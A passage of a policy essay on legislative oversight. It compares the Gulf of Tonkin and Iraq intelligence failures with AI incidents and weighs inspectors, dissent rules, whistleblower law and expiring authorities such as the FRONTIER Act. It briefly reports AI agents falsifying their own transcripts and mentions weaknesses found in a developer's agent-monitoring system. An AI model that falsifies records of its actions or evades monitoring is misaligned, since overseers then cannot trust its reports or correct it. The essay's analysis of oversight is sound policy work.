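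In one respect, an AI inquiry would be harder than one that relies on a flight recorder, which cannot rewrite its own data. OpenAI's agents learned to make a transcript show things they had not done. METR argued in an October post, summarised in its *Updates*, that developers should protect the tools they use to observe agents as critical security systems.

In 1964, an investigator with access to the original records could have quickly changed what senators knew. The NSA did not ask the listening team on the Maddox for proof of the second attack until 6 August, and the team replied in less than five hours that it had none. An investigator who had asked on the 5th could have had that answer before the hearing began.

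The 2002 case would have been harder to check. The main source on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants was a defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted making the story up. He was living in Germany, and German intelligence would not let American officers question him. An investigator for Congress probably couldn't have questioned him either, but could have told members how little the agencies knew about him.

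### Experts who work for the legislature

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on technical questions. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, sat on its board. The office produced about 750 studies. The new Republican majority stopped funding it in 1995, which saved a little over $20 million a year, but Congress never repealed the law that established it.

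In 2002 the office could have helped most with the aluminium tubes. It had published a technical paper on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in 1993 that covered gas centrifuges. Its engineers could have explained to senators why the Energy Department's opinion on centrifuge parts deserved more weight than the majority view among the agencies. They would have been less useful on chemical weapons, where the problem was a lack of evidence. In 1964 neither engineers nor linguists could have done much without seeing the intercepts.

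Congress has partly replaced the office. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions, and in 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, set up a team to assess science and technology. The team's studies of AI are useful background for legislation, but they normally take months, and the team has no standing right to a developer's transcripts.

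The newest body is the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Representatives George Whitesides, Don Beyer and Nathaniel Moran launched in November 2026 with more than two dozen members. It plans to respond rapidly when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised. According to Lau and colleagues, it will use members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to assess the causes and inform Congress's response. These contacts could be valuable in the first days of a crisis, when members need to know whom to call, but they would include the people whose account Congress needs to check. A caucus is also an informal group, as was the Congressional Human Rights Caucus that heard the incubator story in 1990, and it lacks a committee's power to subpoena records or put witnesses under oath.

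A select committee on AI could have those powers. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become House speaker in January, did not rule one out in October, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions, as Lau and colleagues also report.

Another option is to improve the executive's own knowledge. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk. His bill would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before release. The agency would normally have 30 days to examine them, and a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline. The reviews would make officials less dependent on what developers told them. Members of Congress would still need their own experts with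 security clearances to judge whether the NSA's conclusions were right.

### Dissent that reaches members

Congress could require any public summary of an intelligence estimate to include each agency's dissent and name the agency, unless officials explain to Congress why that information has to stay secret. This rule would have greatly improved the 2002 white paper by showing readers which agencies disagreed about the tubes and the unmanned aircraft. It would have added nothing about chemical weapons, because no agency had dissented on that point.

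A rule requiring officials to give Congress formal dissents would have missed the most important disagreement of 1964. The analysts at San Miguel read the supposed attack warning differently from those at Phu Bai, but they sent out their version as an ordinary report that nobody labelled a dissent. The rule would have had to cover any report that contradicted the account officials were giving Congress, starting with Herrick's cable.

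Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary of commerce would have to consult the under secretary for AI security before restricting a model in an emergency, but would not need the under secretary's agreement. Within three days, the secretary would have to send four congressional committees the order, the reasons for it and any technical assessment. The secretary would not have to tell them if the under secretary had objected, though Congress could add that requirement in a sentence.

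Some dissenters will speak only if the law protects them. The Pentagon officer who tipped off Wayne Morse about the raids in 1964 had no safe way to do so. Since 1998, intelligence employees have been able to legally take an "urgent concern", including a classified one, to the congressional intelligence committees through an inspector general. That law was in force when Congress voted on Iraq in 2002, but it was better suited to reporting a false statement or a serious abuse than an analyst's disagreement about what the evidence meant.

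Staff at AI companies have less protection. SB 53 forbids California's frontier developers from punishing employees who assess or manage safety risks if they warn the state attorney general or a federal authority about a catastrophic danger. The law doesn't list legislators among the people they can warn, though state officials may pass their reports on to the legislature. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act has been in committee since May 2025. Broadband Breakfast reports that no committee has begun debating and amending either that bill or a broader one supporting AI whistleblowers.

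For now, the frankest witnesses are often people who have already left their companies. Kokotajlo (2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*) told the same Senate hearing that he had resigned from OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence in it and partly to "speak more freely about the industry". Former employees can explain how a company works, but they usually don't know what has happened there recently. Even good legal protection for current employees might not have produced a warning before the Hugging Face attack, because no employee had understood everything the agents were doing.

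### A power that expires

A legislature that cannot check an account in time can grant less power, for less time, and check the account before granting more. This invented clause shows how that might work for a use of force:

1. The President may use the armed forces to prevent further attacks of the kind described in the attached statement of facts, and for no other purpose.
2. Within 7 days the President shall give the Inspector the original records on which the statement rests, and all records that cast doubt on it.
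3. Within 30 days the Inspector shall report to both chambers whether the records support each stated fact.
4. This authority ends 60 days after enactment unless a new Act renews it.
5. Nothing in this Act limits the President's power to repel an attack that is under way.

The inspector would be someone whom the leaders of both parties had chosen before the crisis, with a small cleared staff.

If Johnson had signed this on 10 August 1964 instead of the Tonkin resolution, his statement of facts would have claimed that North Vietnamese boats attacked on 2 August, that they attacked again on 4 August, and that nothing had provoked them. The inspector would have received the records by 17 August and reported by 9 September. He would have confirmed the first attack. On the second, he would have found Herrick's cable, the negative reply from the Maddox, and intercepts showing that the boats named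 in the original warning were doing salvage work. The Pentagon's files on the coastal raids would have disproved the claim that the boats were unprovoked.

This check depends heavily on officials sending "all records that cast doubt on it". If officials had sent only the NSA's summaries, the inspector might well have confirmed the second attack too.

Johnson could have supported his request for renewal by citing the supposed attack on two other destroyers on 18 September, nine days after the inspector's report was due. But senators who had read that report would have had good reason to suspect another false alarm.

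The authority would have run out on 9 October, less than four weeks before the election, and Congress might well have renewed it. The clause would not have stopped the air strikes of 5 August, which Johnson ordered before Congress voted. It would have made a larger difference in 1965, when Johnson would have needed a law that covered combat troops to send them with the approval of Congress. By then he had better evidence of an attack, because Viet Cong fighters had killed eight Americans at Pleiku, in South Vietnam, on 7 February. Congress might still have voted for the war, but it would have been voting on whether to send an army, after an attack that had really happened.

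The clause relies on an expiry date partly for legal reasons. The Tonkin resolution let Congress end the president's authority by a vote he could not veto, but in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress cannot use such votes to cancel powers it has given the executive. A stricter clause would end the authority as soon as the inspector found a stated fact unsupported. Courts might object to that too, because it would let an officer who answers to Congress end a law's effect.

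Under the same clause, the Iraq authority would have expired on 15 December 2002. By then the midterm elections were over and UN inspectors were back in Iraq, so members would have had less to fear from voters and more evidence. If Congress had renewed the authority for another 60 days, it would have voted again in mid-February 2003, a month before the invasion, when the inspectors had still found no stockpiles. Congress might have renewed it both times, given that the House of Commons voted for war in March, but a member who had trusted the white paper in October would have had two chances to reconsider.

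The FRONTIER Act comes closest to this design for AI. The secretary of commerce could restrict a model for 45 days on a preliminary judgment that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. To restrict it for longer, the secretary would have to set out the factual basis in writing, and the resulting order would last 90 days. Each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at the time. The secretary could not issue a second 45-day order on the same facts.

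These limits are much tighter than those in the AI Kill Switch Act. But the official who issued the order would also make each new finding, and could renew the order any number of times. The developer could ask for a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. If the developer agreed with the secretary, or was afraid to object, nobody outside the executive would have to examine the evidence. Requiring an inspector's report before each renewal would close that gap.

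### What the checks cost

The sample clause lets the president act first, which largely avoids the objection that a real attack leaves no time for checks. But an inspector's report on day 30 comes too late to stop an invasion launched on day 10. The clause suits AI shutdowns better because they are easier to reverse. What happens after a missed deadline also matters. Under Gottheimer's bill, the developer gains if the government is slow. Under the sample clause, the president's authority lapses whether or not the inspector has finished, so the president has a reason to hand over the records promptly.

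Every outsider who sees secret records could leak them or have them stolen. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its own systems that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models, and others later probed its infrastructure systematically. METR believes they did not reach any sensitive information. The FRONTIER Act would let developers restrict auditors from taking notes or removing documents. This would reduce the risk of leaks but make it harder for a second expert to check the first one's work.

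Members may also not read additional reports. Few senators read the National Intelligence Estimate in 2002, although they had asked for it. The FRONTIER Act would produce yearly audits, quarterly risk summaries and assessments at least every six months, most of them for officials. Members would be more likely to read an inspector's report with one line for each disputed fact. Better still, committees could have the inspector and any dissenting officials testify before the vote.

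The investigators may also come to depend on the companies they investigate. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* criticizes existing state laws for leaving developers "grading their own homework" and recommends independent verification. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers and the Government Accountability Office to report every year on the verifiers' independence. But each developer would choose its own verifier, which might soften its findings in order to be hired again.

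METR's record suggests that repeated contact with companies does not always make investigators timid. In October, after the Hugging Face inquiry, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. They could do this only because OpenAI gave them access. Congress could reduce this dependence by charging all large developers a levy and assigning investigators itself, so that a company could not drop an investigator who had embarrassed it.
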